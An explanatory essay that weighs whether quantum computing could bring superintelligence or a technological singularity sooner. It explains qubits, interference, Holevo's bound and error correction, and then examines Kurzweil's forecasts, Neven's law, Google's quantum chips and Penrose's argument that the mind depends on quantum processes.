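# Could quantum computing bring superintelligence and a technological singularity sooner?

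## What the claim says and what a quantum computer does

A quantum computer stores information in the states of tiny physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and computes by using quantum mechanics to change those states. Paul Benioff, Richard Feynman and David Deutsch developed the idea in the 1980s. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors that needs enormously fewer steps than any known method for ordinary ("classical") computers. Since then, a number of futurists and technologists have argued that quantum computers could speed up artificial intelligence in a similar way, so that it surpasses human intelligence sooner, though many researchers who design quantum algorithms doubt this.

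The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "singularity" has several meanings and partly because a popular misconception about quantum computers makes the claim look much stronger than it is.

### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* by the philosopher Bostrom (1998): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it runs on, so a quantum computer could qualify, as could a digital one or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they lack some ordinary human abilities. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example. He also distinguished superintelligence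 in this sense from what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) set a higher bar, requiring an intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

An intelligence explosion is a process that could produce such a mind. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than people can. The better machine can design a better one still, and human intelligence falls far behind. Chalmers split the argument into premises that a critic can attack one at a time: there will be human-level AI, it will soon lead to AI above human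 level, and that will soon lead to superintelligence.

Chalmers also separated this from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose human-level AI systems design processors, and each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point. A speed explosion depends on faster hardware, but an intelligence explosion may not. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a case where better software alone keeps the feedback loop going from cases where the loop also needs better chip designs, or better chips and more factories. New hardware of any sort, including quantum computers, would add little in the software-only case.

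The singularity is the effect superintelligence would have on history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered superhuman intelligence its essence and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put more emphasis on the speed of technological change. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that human life is irreversibly transformed, and Kurzweil dated it to 2045 in a question-and-answer piece about the book.

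These ideas differ, and their bolder forms contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do) smoothly to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict anything past the arrival of smarter minds. It also contradicts Good, since progress should stop following the old curve once machines do the designing. A workable middle definition is that the singularity is a point after which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast to foresee.

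Superintelligence, an intelligence explosion and a singularity could therefore have separate dates. Human engineers might build a superintelligence slowly, without an intelligence explosion. The superintelligence might then spend twenty years waiting for factories, with no singularity in that time. A quantum computer could in principle change one of these dates without changing the others.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

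A classical bit is 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum unit of information, has a state written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (Yuen, 2018) describe a qubit as a complex unit vector in two dimensions. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement also leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so α and β are lost and measuring it again gives the same result.

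So far a qubit resembles a coin under a cup, but amplitudes can be negative and probabilities can't. Programmers change amplitudes with gates, which are reversible operations on one or two qubits at a time. A common one, the Hadamard gate, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 both have amplitude +1/2, and these add to 1. Physicists call this interference. It has no counterpart in ordinary probability, where tossing a coin a second time never makes the result less random.

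Three qubits have eight possible readings, from 000 to 111, and their state has an amplitude for each. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. At 300 qubits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of the excitement about quantum computing and AI is based on this number, as is the idea that a small quantum chip could hold or process more than all the data centres on Earth.

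But measuring three qubits returns three bits, and no other way of measuring them can extract more information. Alexander Holevo proved this limit in 1973. Müller-Hermes (2021), in *Encoding classical information into quantum states*, gives the general rule that a quantum system with d dimensions cannot reliably store more than log(d) classical bits. For three qubits, d is 8, and log base 2 of 8 is 3. For 300 qubits, the limit is 300 bits, about enough for a short sentence. The amplitudes matter a great deal while the computation runs, but nobody can read them out at the end.

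### Why "it tries every answer at once" is wrong

Popular accounts often wrongly describe a quantum computer as a machine that tests all possible answers in parallel and picks the right one. A small problem of a kind that Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani devised in the 1990s illustrates the mistake.

Suppose a routine contains a hidden three-bit pattern, such as 101. The routine takes any three-bit string and returns 1 if the string and the pattern both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. Each use of the routine is a query. A classical computer needs three queries to find the pattern, such as 100, 010 and 001, because the pattern has three bits and each answer supplies one.

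A quantum computer begins with three qubits at 000 and applies a Hadamard gate to each, which gives all eight three-bit strings the same amplitude, 1/√8, or about 0.354. One query then flips the sign of the amplitude wherever the routine's answer is 1, which happens for four of the eight strings. At this point the machine is popularly described as having tried everything at once. But if the operator measures now, every string has probability 1/8, because probabilities are the squares of the amplitudes and squaring removes the minus signs. The operator gets a random string that has nothing to do with the pattern, just as if they had tossed three coins.

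The computation works only because another round of Hadamard gates comes before the measurement. After these gates, each of the eight strings contributes an amplitude of +1/8 or −1/8 to each of the eight possible results. The sign is the one the string already has, flipped if the string and the result share a 1 in an odd number of places. Here is the sum of these amplitudes for the right answer and two of the seven wrong ones.

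| String | Sign after the query | Contribution to 101 | Contribution to 000 | Contribution to 001 |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 000 | + | +1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
| 001 | − | +1/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| 010 | + | +1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
| 011 | − | +1/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| 100 | − | +1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| 101 | + | +1/8 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| 110 | − | +1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| 111 | + | +1/8 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
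| Total | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other five wrong answers cancel in the same way, so the measurement gives 101 with certainty after one query instead of three. The result contains three bits, the most Holevo's bound allows.

The cancellation worked because Bernstein and Vazirani knew the problem's structure in advance. Whatever the hidden pattern is, this structure lines up the signs so that one more round of gates cancels every other answer. Designing a quantum algorithm mostly means finding a structure like this, and for most problems nobody has found one. When a problem has no structure, as in a search for one marked item in an unsorted list, each query makes the wrong answers only slightly less likely. The best possible speedup is then quadratic, so a task of N steps takes about √N.

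A quantum computer's speed relative to a classical one therefore depends on the problem. It is dramatically faster on a few known problems and moderately faster on a larger group. On the rest, it needs at least as many steps, and each step is slower.

### Errors and logical qubits

The discussion above assumed perfect gates. Real qubits are fragile, and even on good hardware a two-qubit gate fails roughly once in a thousand uses, while many algorithms of interest need billions of gates in a row. We can't make backup copies because the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the amplitudes.

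Error correction overcomes both obstacles. In the simplest scheme, an engineer spreads one qubit's amplitudes over three qubits, as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. If noise flips the first qubit, the state becomes α|100⟩ + β|011⟩. The machine checks whether the first two qubits agree (they do not) and whether the last two agree (they do). These results show that the first qubit flipped. They are the same for both halves of the state, so they reveal nothing about α and β. The machine then flips the qubit back. If each qubit flips with probability 0.1%, the scheme fails only when two or more flip together, which happens about three times in a million.

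Noise can also reverse the sign between the two halves, which this code can't detect, so working codes are larger. The surface code, long the standard, needs roughly a thousand physical qubits to make one qubit reliable enough for very long computations. Newer codes aim to use far fewer. The protected unit is called a logical qubit, and a fault-tolerant quantum computer is a machine that corrects errors fast enough to run long programs on logical qubits. Companies usually report physical qubits in their announcements, while algorithm papers usually give numbers of logical qubits, so confusing the two makes fault-tolerant machines look much closer than they are.

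### Four claims under one name

"Quantum computing will bring superintelligence sooner" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave another untouched.

The hardware version of the claim is that quantum chips will succeed silicon and keep computing power growing when ordinary chips stall. Early forecasts of superintelligence rested on Moore's law. Bostrom proposed restating the law as growth in computing power per dollar, because machines might become more powerful without smaller transistors. In a note on the longer term, he also mentioned molecular nanotechnology and "maybe quantum computing". The three-qubit example gives a reason to doubt the hardware version, because an extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes but not the amount of arbitrary work the machine can do.

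The algorithm version of the claim is more specific because it depends on whether a particular algorithm speeds up a particular job. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and researchers have proposed quantum methods for linear algebra and search, as well as learning models that are themselves quantum circuits.

Another version of the claim holds that intelligence itself needs quantum physics. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and he and Stuart Hameroff located them in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Bostrom found this implausible and assumed the opposite. Chalmers noted that even if Penrose were right, engineers could still build artificial systems that use the same processes. Unlike the other versions, this one makes quantum hardware a requirement rather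 than a way to speed up progress. But it supports the case for quantum computing less than it might seem to, because a quantum computer runs algorithms and Penrose's processes are supposed to be non-algorithmic.

In the chemistry version of the claim, a quantum computer would help AI indirectly, and the AI itself would still run entirely on classical computers. Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer is a natural tool for simulating them, and better simulations might lead to better chips or cheaper energy for data centres.

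### What "sooner" has to mean

"Materially sooner" is a comparison between two histories, one with useful quantum computers and one without. The acceleration is how much earlier superintelligence arrives in the history that has them. If a future superintelligence runs partly on quantum hardware, that alone is not evidence of acceleration, because it might have arrived in the same year without that hardware. If AI systems design the first good quantum computer after an intelligence explosion has begun, that computer cannot have started the explosion, but it might still speed up what follows, including the singularity.

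A rough calculation helps to keep the sizes straight. Let R be the number of years between the first useful quantum machine and the date at which superintelligence would arrive anyway. Suppose that a share f of that time goes on work which quantum computers do k times faster. The saving is then

R × f × (1 − 1/k).

With R at five years and f at 10%, even an infinitely fast quantum computer saves only six months. With f at 50% and k at 10, it saves two and a quarter years. The model is crude because it ignores feedback, where early gains speed up later ones. But however the model is refined, the saving can't exceed R, and it is zero if superintelligence comes before the useful quantum machine, no matter how good the algorithms are.

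How much sooner counts as materially sooner is a matter of convention. A year seems a sensible minimum, because forecasts vary so widely that a difference of a few weeks would be negligible. Chalmers listed predictions of superhuman or human-level machines for dates from 2000 to 2030, while he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at only somewhat over one half.

For a version of the claim to clear this floor, it has to pass five tests.

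1. The task must be a real bottleneck in AI. Shor's algorithm is the most celebrated quantum speedup there is, and training a language model involves no factoring of large numbers. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and not hardware. Training runs have grown enormously since, so that judgement needs a fresh look, but the question behind it stands.

2. The quantum method must beat the best classical method, including methods that people invent in response. This has already gone wrong several times: a quantum algorithm promised an exponential speedup, and then someone found a classical algorithm that removed most of it, a result known as dequantization.

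3. Getting the data in and the answer out must be affordable. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, which looks like a neat way to hold a million trained parameters. By Holevo's bound each run returns at most 20 bits, so reading out even one bit per parameter takes more than 50,000 runs. Loading a million unstructured numbers at the start has its own price, generally about a million steps.

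4. The running time must be practical. A speedup counts steps, and users wait in seconds. Since error-corrected quantum steps are far slower than the steps of a classical chip, a smaller number of them pays off only beyond some size of problem, and that size may correspond to a computation lasting centuries.

5. The machine must exist in time, with enough logical qubits, before superintelligence arrives by other means.

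A version that fails any one of these tests saves no appreciable time. The tests apply directly to the hardware and algorithm versions. The brain version must first establish its premise about brains. The chemistry version requires the most steps. Its simulations must pass the tests as chemistry, with materials design as the bottleneck. Then someone must make the new material in a laboratory, build a factory process around it and ship the chips, and the time this takes comes out of R.

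## Check whether the singularity forecasts depend on quantum hardware

Kurzweil got his 2045 date for the singularity from a short calculation in his 2005 book, and none of its steps uses a quantum computer. But the calculation needs computing to keep getting cheaper for about forty years, and he didn't expect flat silicon chips to make that possible for so long. If quantum computers were the only possible replacement for those chips, the forecast would depend on them.

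### How Kurzweil got to 2045

The calculation compares the computing power the world adds each year with that of all human brains combined. It uses three numbers: the computing power of one brain, the computing power of $1,000 of hardware, and the amount the world spends on hardware each year.

Kurzweil collected several estimates of the brain's computing power, each scaled up from a small, well-understood part. The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the image-processing layer of the retina, which detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. He estimated that a robot needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that bit of retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second. An estimate from the hearing system also gave 10¹⁴, and one from the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil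 rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. For ten billion people, that makes 10²⁶ computations a second.

He put world spending on computation at more than $100 billion a year when he wrote, rising to $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so the rest is multiplication. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the steps, which come to this:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
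| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Computations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Lots of $1,000 spent per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New computing power per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New machines compared with all brains | equal | a billion times more |

Kurzweil thought that computing power equal to humanity's would not change history enough to count as a singularity, so he put the singularity in the second column. AI Impacts found this choice hard to understand. Factories producing that much computing power every year in the early 2030s would presumably already be disruptive, and nothing in particular happens at a factor of a billion. The choice moves the date by more than ten years.

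The speed of the improvement matters as much. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. If "early 2030s" means 2032, they have to fit into 13 years, so what $1,000 buys must double about every five months. When Kurzweil wrote, he put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to go on shrinking. If it had stayed at a year, the second column would belong to the early 2060s. (His figures don't quite agree with each other. Elsewhere in the book he expected $1,000 to match a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10¹⁹. Starting from there, a doubling every eight months is enough.)

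These rates also let us estimate how much sooner quantum computing could bring the singularity. Suppose quantum computers made all computing a thousand times cheaper in the 2030s, which is far more than anyone has shown they can do. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, so at five months per doubling, the singularity would come about four years sooner. Kurzweil calculated the effect of a similar error in his forecast, using slower doublings. If he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come about eight years later than he predicted.

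Hardware has fallen behind his schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ computations a second by 2025, or by around 2020 with shortcuts such as specialised chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in early 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations a second. That is about 1/200 of the computing speed per dollar he expected, although the gap is much smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models often use.

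Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depended on software as well as hardware. He thought affordable hardware would be ready by around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, with scanners whose resolution doubled every year. On that timetable, a faster computer in 2020 would have done little to bring human-level AI sooner, because the brain research would not have been finished. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, he kept both dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

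### What was supposed to replace silicon

Kurzweil expected computing to keep getting cheaper because it had done so through a series of technologies. He counted shrinking transistors on a chip as the fifth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. As one levelled off, investors and researchers turned to the next, which was usually already in use somewhere. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by about 1960 transistors were selling well in portable radios. Across all five technologies, the doubling time for price-performance (the computation a fixed sum buys) fell from three years in the early twentieth century to about one year.

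The four past handovers did happen, but they don't guarantee that a fifth will happen on time or as smoothly. Bostrom was more careful about this in 1998. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and that forecasters looking further ahead should directly examine what physics allows.

His forecast also required much less computing power. He asked when the best supercomputer would match one brain, which he estimated at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The upper figure comes from multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed the upper one in 2018. Both are classical machines, so his hardware forecast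 came true without quantum computing.

The near-term options Bostrom discussed in the main text were finer ways of etching chips, more layers, bigger wafers, new materials such as gallium arsenide, and wiring more processors together. He wrote "maybe quantum computing" in a note about what might come after those. The note is too tentative to quote as a forecast that quantum computers will bring superintelligence.

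In a talk for Edge a few years before his 2005 book, Kurzweil said he expected three-dimensional computing to replace flat chips once transistors were only a few atoms wide. He pointed out that the brain already computes in three dimensions, with a hundred trillion connections working at the same time. The book lists eight technologies that might make this possible. The first is carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil calls the best bet in a heading. Then come computing with single molecules, circuits that assemble themselves, circuits built by imitating biology, DNA, electron spin and light. Quantum computing comes last, and he described it as being at a much earlier stage than the others. The best quantum computers of the time had about ten qubits.

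Kurzweil wrote that a quantum computer with a thousand qubits would test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential solutions simultaneously, a popular explanation that the three-qubit example in the first section contradicts. He still didn't base his forecast on quantum computing, for two reasons. He saw that quantum computers suit only a special set of problems, and he worried that each extra qubit might double the difficulty of building the machine as well as its power, leaving no net gain. He concluded that "the ultimate role of quantum computing remains unresolved" and that even a machine with hundreds of entangled qubits would remain a special-purpose device.

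He also grouped quantum computers with DNA and optical computers, which apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. He thought this was fine for processing sights and sounds, but that learning and reasoning would need processors that can each do something different. So even on his generous account, quantum computers were the wrong sort of machine for the part of intelligence that matters most here.

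Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) describes Kurzweil as arguing that new paradigms "based on quantum effects" would take over from shrinking transistors. The phrase is easy to misread as a reference to quantum computers, but many devices, such as spin-based memory, exploit quantum effects and still use ordinary bits. Kurzweil pointed out that even a conventional transistor relies on quantum tunnelling, in which electrons pass through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb. Quantum computers are a much narrower category because they have to keep quantum amplitudes intact throughout a calculation.

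### What he said later, and what his critics said

Kurzweil repeated the point at the Singularity Summit in 2009. The physicist Michael Nielsen, co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, had just explained the subject to the audience. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Kurzweil said during the question session that he did not think AI needed quantum computing to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. He said so again in his own remarks that day.

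Nielsen suggested a different connection to the audience, in which the first wave of AIs might run on conventional machines, then work out how to use quantum computers and build a second wave of better AIs, possibly within hours. The idea is respectable, but in this scenario quantum computers come too late to bring the first superintelligence any sooner.

Kurzweil sounded more excited about quantum computing in 2023. In his introduction to *A conversation with Michele Reilly of Turing*, an interview with the head of a quantum hardware company, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that quantum computers hold the potential for "a massive and discontinuous change in available computing power". The same introduction explains why he had written so little on the subject. His law of accelerating returns describes the exponential improvement of technology by date. A quantum computer's power grows with its number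 of qubits, for a limited range of applications, and no law predicts how many qubits there will be in a given year. He therefore thought his law had little bearing on quantum computing. Any sudden jump from quantum computing would be in addition to his 2045 forecast, which doesn't include one.

Reilly was blunter, telling Kurzweil that the quantum machines then available through the cloud did nothing a laptop couldn't. She thought regular announcements of higher qubit counts were a distraction, because companies were putting off the expensive parts: error correction, getting data in and out, and removing heat from the ordinary electronics that run the qubits. She was selling a rival design, and her prediction that the competing efforts would collapse within a few years has not come true, but her list of neglected costs is still a good one.

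Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has spent most of his career on what quantum computers can and can't do, is well placed to judge whether Kurzweil's forecasts depend on them. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson quibbled with Kurzweil's description of quantum computing but wrote that Kurzweil "wisely chose not to base his conclusions" on it. He disagreed with Kurzweil mainly on other points. He doubted that the exponential trends would continue, and he thought that researchers asking "how can we build a human-level AI?" should first answer some of the easier questions on which it depends, since they couldn't answer those either. If forced to guess, he said, human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

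Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the post. He agreed that Moore's law can't predict when AI will arrive, because AI depends on research breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. But he thought Aaronson had made the opposite mistake, which was to treat how hard a problem feels when you don't know how to solve it as evidence that the solution is far away. Powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. Yudkowsky has been closer to right so far, and by 2022 Aaronson had taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson expected a wait of centuries and Yudkowsky thought nobody could tell, but neither treated the arrival of quantum computers as something that would settle the date.

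Quantum computing can't get around the theoretical limits of conventional computers, as opposed to their limits of speed or memory. The blogger who covered the summit for The New Atlantis thought that much of the hope for the singularity rests on whether it can. Given enough time and memory, a classical computer can calculate every amplitude of a quantum computer with ordinary arithmetic, so any problem that is uncomputable for one is uncomputable for the other. Aaronson made the related point against Kurzweil that, past a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, some faster and some slower.

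Michio Kaku, a physicist and popular author, makes a much stronger claim in his 2023 book *Quantum Supremacy*. He presents quantum computers as the successors to digital ones and expects them and AI to strengthen each other. But his argument relies on the mistaken idea that a quantum computer examines all possibilities at once, which is also the source of much of the book's excitement. Kurzweil shared this idea but drew a modest conclusion from it. Without it, Kaku would have to justify his broader claim separately for each task.

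### Why a qubit count doesn't fit on Kurzweil's chart

Someone could still try to repair the forecast by adding quantum computers as the next technology on the price-performance curve. They would need to know how many computations per second a machine with n qubits performs, and they might be tempted to base that number on 2ⁿ, the number of amplitudes in its state.

Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵, and a single gate can change all of them. At a million gates a second, this looks like 10²¹ computations a second. Kurzweil's figure for a human brain is 10¹⁶, so by this count the chip would match 100,000 brains.

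A programmer can't assign the 10¹⁵ changes as separate pieces of work. An ordinary computer that does 10¹⁵ operations can do a different one each time, such as multiplying two numbers and then comparing two others. A quantum gate does one simple thing across the whole state, so the programmer can't choose a single amplitude and do something different with it, and the final measurement gives 50 bits. The figure of 10²¹ measures how much work a classical computer would have to do to imitate the chip by tracking every amplitude. Many things are hard to imitate without being powerful computers, including a glass of water, whose molecules no supercomputer could track individually.

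Kurzweil addressed this problem in the 2005 book, using a rock as his example. He estimated that the atoms in a kilogram of rock change state about 10⁴² times a second, which is in some sense an enormous amount of computation, but none of it is useful. He therefore proposed that if two methods give the same result, only the computation needed by the more efficient one should count. This rule is easy to adapt to quantum computers by counting the steps that the best classical method would need to get the same answer.

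The credit then varies enormously from task to task. The three tasks below all use a register of 20 qubits, which has 1,048,576 amplitudes. When the data is a list, looking at one item counts as one query.

| Task | Classical queries | Quantum queries | Classical queries replaced by each quantum query |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Tell whether a list of 1,048,576 bits contains an odd number of 1s | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 2 |
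| Find a hidden 20-bit pattern (the problem from the first section) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Find one marked item among 1,048,576 | up to 1,048,575 | about 800 | about 1,300 |

If we had counted amplitudes, every row would show a million. Factoring is not in the table, but its credit keeps rising as the numbers being factored get longer. The figures do not yet account for the slowness of quantum hardware, which would lower each one.

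Unlike the technologies in Kurzweil's history, a quantum computer has a separate position on the chart for each task. A transistor could do every job that a vacuum tube did and was smaller and cheaper, so Kurzweil could plot both on one curve. For a forecast of AI, the relevant position is the quantum computer's position for the work AI systems need done.

### Neven's law

In 2019 Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing lab, proposed a quantum version of Moore's law, in which quantum computers were gaining on classical ones at a doubly exponential rate. An exponential sequence such as 2, 4, 8, 16 becomes doubly exponential when its numbers are used as exponents of 2, which gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The work a classical computer must do to simulate n qubits grows as 2ⁿ. If better engineering also makes the number of usable qubits grow exponentially with time, the gap between the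 two kinds of machine grows doubly exponentially.

Neven based this on his colleagues' experience. In December 2018 they could use a laptop to check a calculation from their best quantum chip. In January, with an improved chip, they needed a powerful desktop computer. By February they had to request time on Google's server network.

Progress after that was slower and messier. In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to do a task that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM answered that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In 2021 a group of Chinese physicists did a version of it in about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. Neven's law is about the ratio of quantum to classical computing power, and better methods had greatly improved the classical side. Google made its next big claim in December 2024, when it said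 its 105-qubit Willow chip had done a harder version of the task in under five minutes, compared with an estimated 10²⁵ years for a supercomputer.

Qubit counts rose from 53 to 105 in five years, which is about one doubling. That still multiplies the number of amplitudes by more than 10¹⁵, so these chips don't show that Neven's law has failed, but two chips are too few to tell a double exponential from any other rising curve. The bigger problem with using the law to forecast AI is the task the chips were tested on. The chip applies randomly chosen gates, and the operators record the output bits. Google picked this task because it is hard for classical computers to simulate, so it favors the quantum machine, and it isn't used to train or run AI models.

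In October 2025 Google reported a calculation on Willow that is closer to being useful than the random task. It measures how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. Google estimated that Willow ran it about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer would. On the random task, the same chip was about 10³⁰ times faster, taking five minutes against 10²⁵ years.

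## Check whether intelligence needs quantum physics

So far, quantum computers have only offered faster ways to do certain tasks. But if human minds did something that no classical computer can do at all, no amount of classical computing power would produce a mind like ours, and we couldn't build superintelligence until we had a different sort of machine.

Roger Penrose made the best-known argument that intelligence needs quantum physics. He argues that understanding relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes. Even if he is right, quantum computers run algorithms, so they would lack those processes just as classical computers do.

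### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can apply them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F strong enough for arithmetic, a sentence G(F) which in effect states that F never contradicts itself. If F is consistent, G(F) is true, but F can't prove it. Penrose argued that a mathematician who trusts F can see that G(F) is true. He concluded that the mathematician's mind can't be running F or any other such system, since the same argument applies to each.

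The weak point is the assumption that we can trust a system to be consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. If the brain runs a program, that program is probably far too big and messy for anyone to check for contradictions, so the person whose brain runs it couldn't tell whether the program's Gödel sentence is true.

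Penrose had a second version, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered more interesting than the first and widely ignored. Penrose (1996) restated it in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine critics. It goes like this:

1. Suppose a formal system F contains every method of proof that I could ever accept. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. I trust my own methods, so if I am F, then F proves only truths.
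3. Add "I am F" to F as an extra axiom and call the result F′. On the same assumption, F′ proves only truths too.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just deduced G(F′) from "I am F", using methods I accept. F′ contains those methods and that assumption, so it should be able to prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers objected to the self-trust in step 2, arguing that any system that is certain of its own soundness falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. Penrose answered that the contradiction arises only if the system may make claims about anything. He limited his argument to claims that a particular program never stops, such as one that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. He described an imaginary being that asserts every true claim of this kind and no false ones, and can safely trust itself.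 But by his own account this being isn't a computer. The example doesn't show that a human mathematician, whose powers are in dispute, can be equally certain.

Penrose's argument is also about an idealised mathematician who makes no mistakes. Real mathematicians do, and the argument doesn't rule out a program that makes mistakes and later corrects most of them. The philosopher John Burgess, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Orchestrated objective reduction*, wrote that logicians generally consider the argument fallacious but disagree about where it goes wrong. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, which according to Koellner he called a "mathematically established fact": either the mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. Penrose has to rule out the second possibility, which Gödel's theorem doesn't do.

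I think a simpler objection to the Gödel argument matters more for forecasting AI. All the proofs people have ever written make a finite list, and for any finite list there is a computer program that prints it. The argument is about what an ideal mathematician could prove given unlimited time. It doesn't show that any particular theorem, invention or conversation is beyond a digital machine.

### Quantum effects in the brain

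Penrose needed somewhere in the brain for the non-computable step to happen, and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules. These are hollow tubes, 24 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between two shapes. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of both shapes. Gravity then makes the superposition collapse in a way that no computer can predict, and the collapse contributes to conscious thought. They expect a superposition of a billion tubulins to collapse in about half a second.

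The superposition has to survive that long in warm, wet tissue. If a passing particle's path depends on where a molecule is, the particle carries away information about the molecule's position, which destroys the interference between the alternatives. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast it happens. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions with water or other ions would destroy this superposition within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical kink travelling along the tube and got 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is a hundred billion times shorter than a quick thought.

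In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about neurons but replied that nobody had proposed his microtubule model. In that model, a kink is in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. In their theory, the two shapes of tubulin differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less, and a superposition with a smaller separation affects its surroundings less, so it lasts longer. They also changed the electrical assumptions and pointed out that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived in the cold, the opposite of what experimenters see.

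| Case | Duration in seconds |
| :--- | :---: |
| Neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule, revised model (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, shielded by gel and ordered water (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Speech, thought and movement, for comparison | 10⁻² to 1 |

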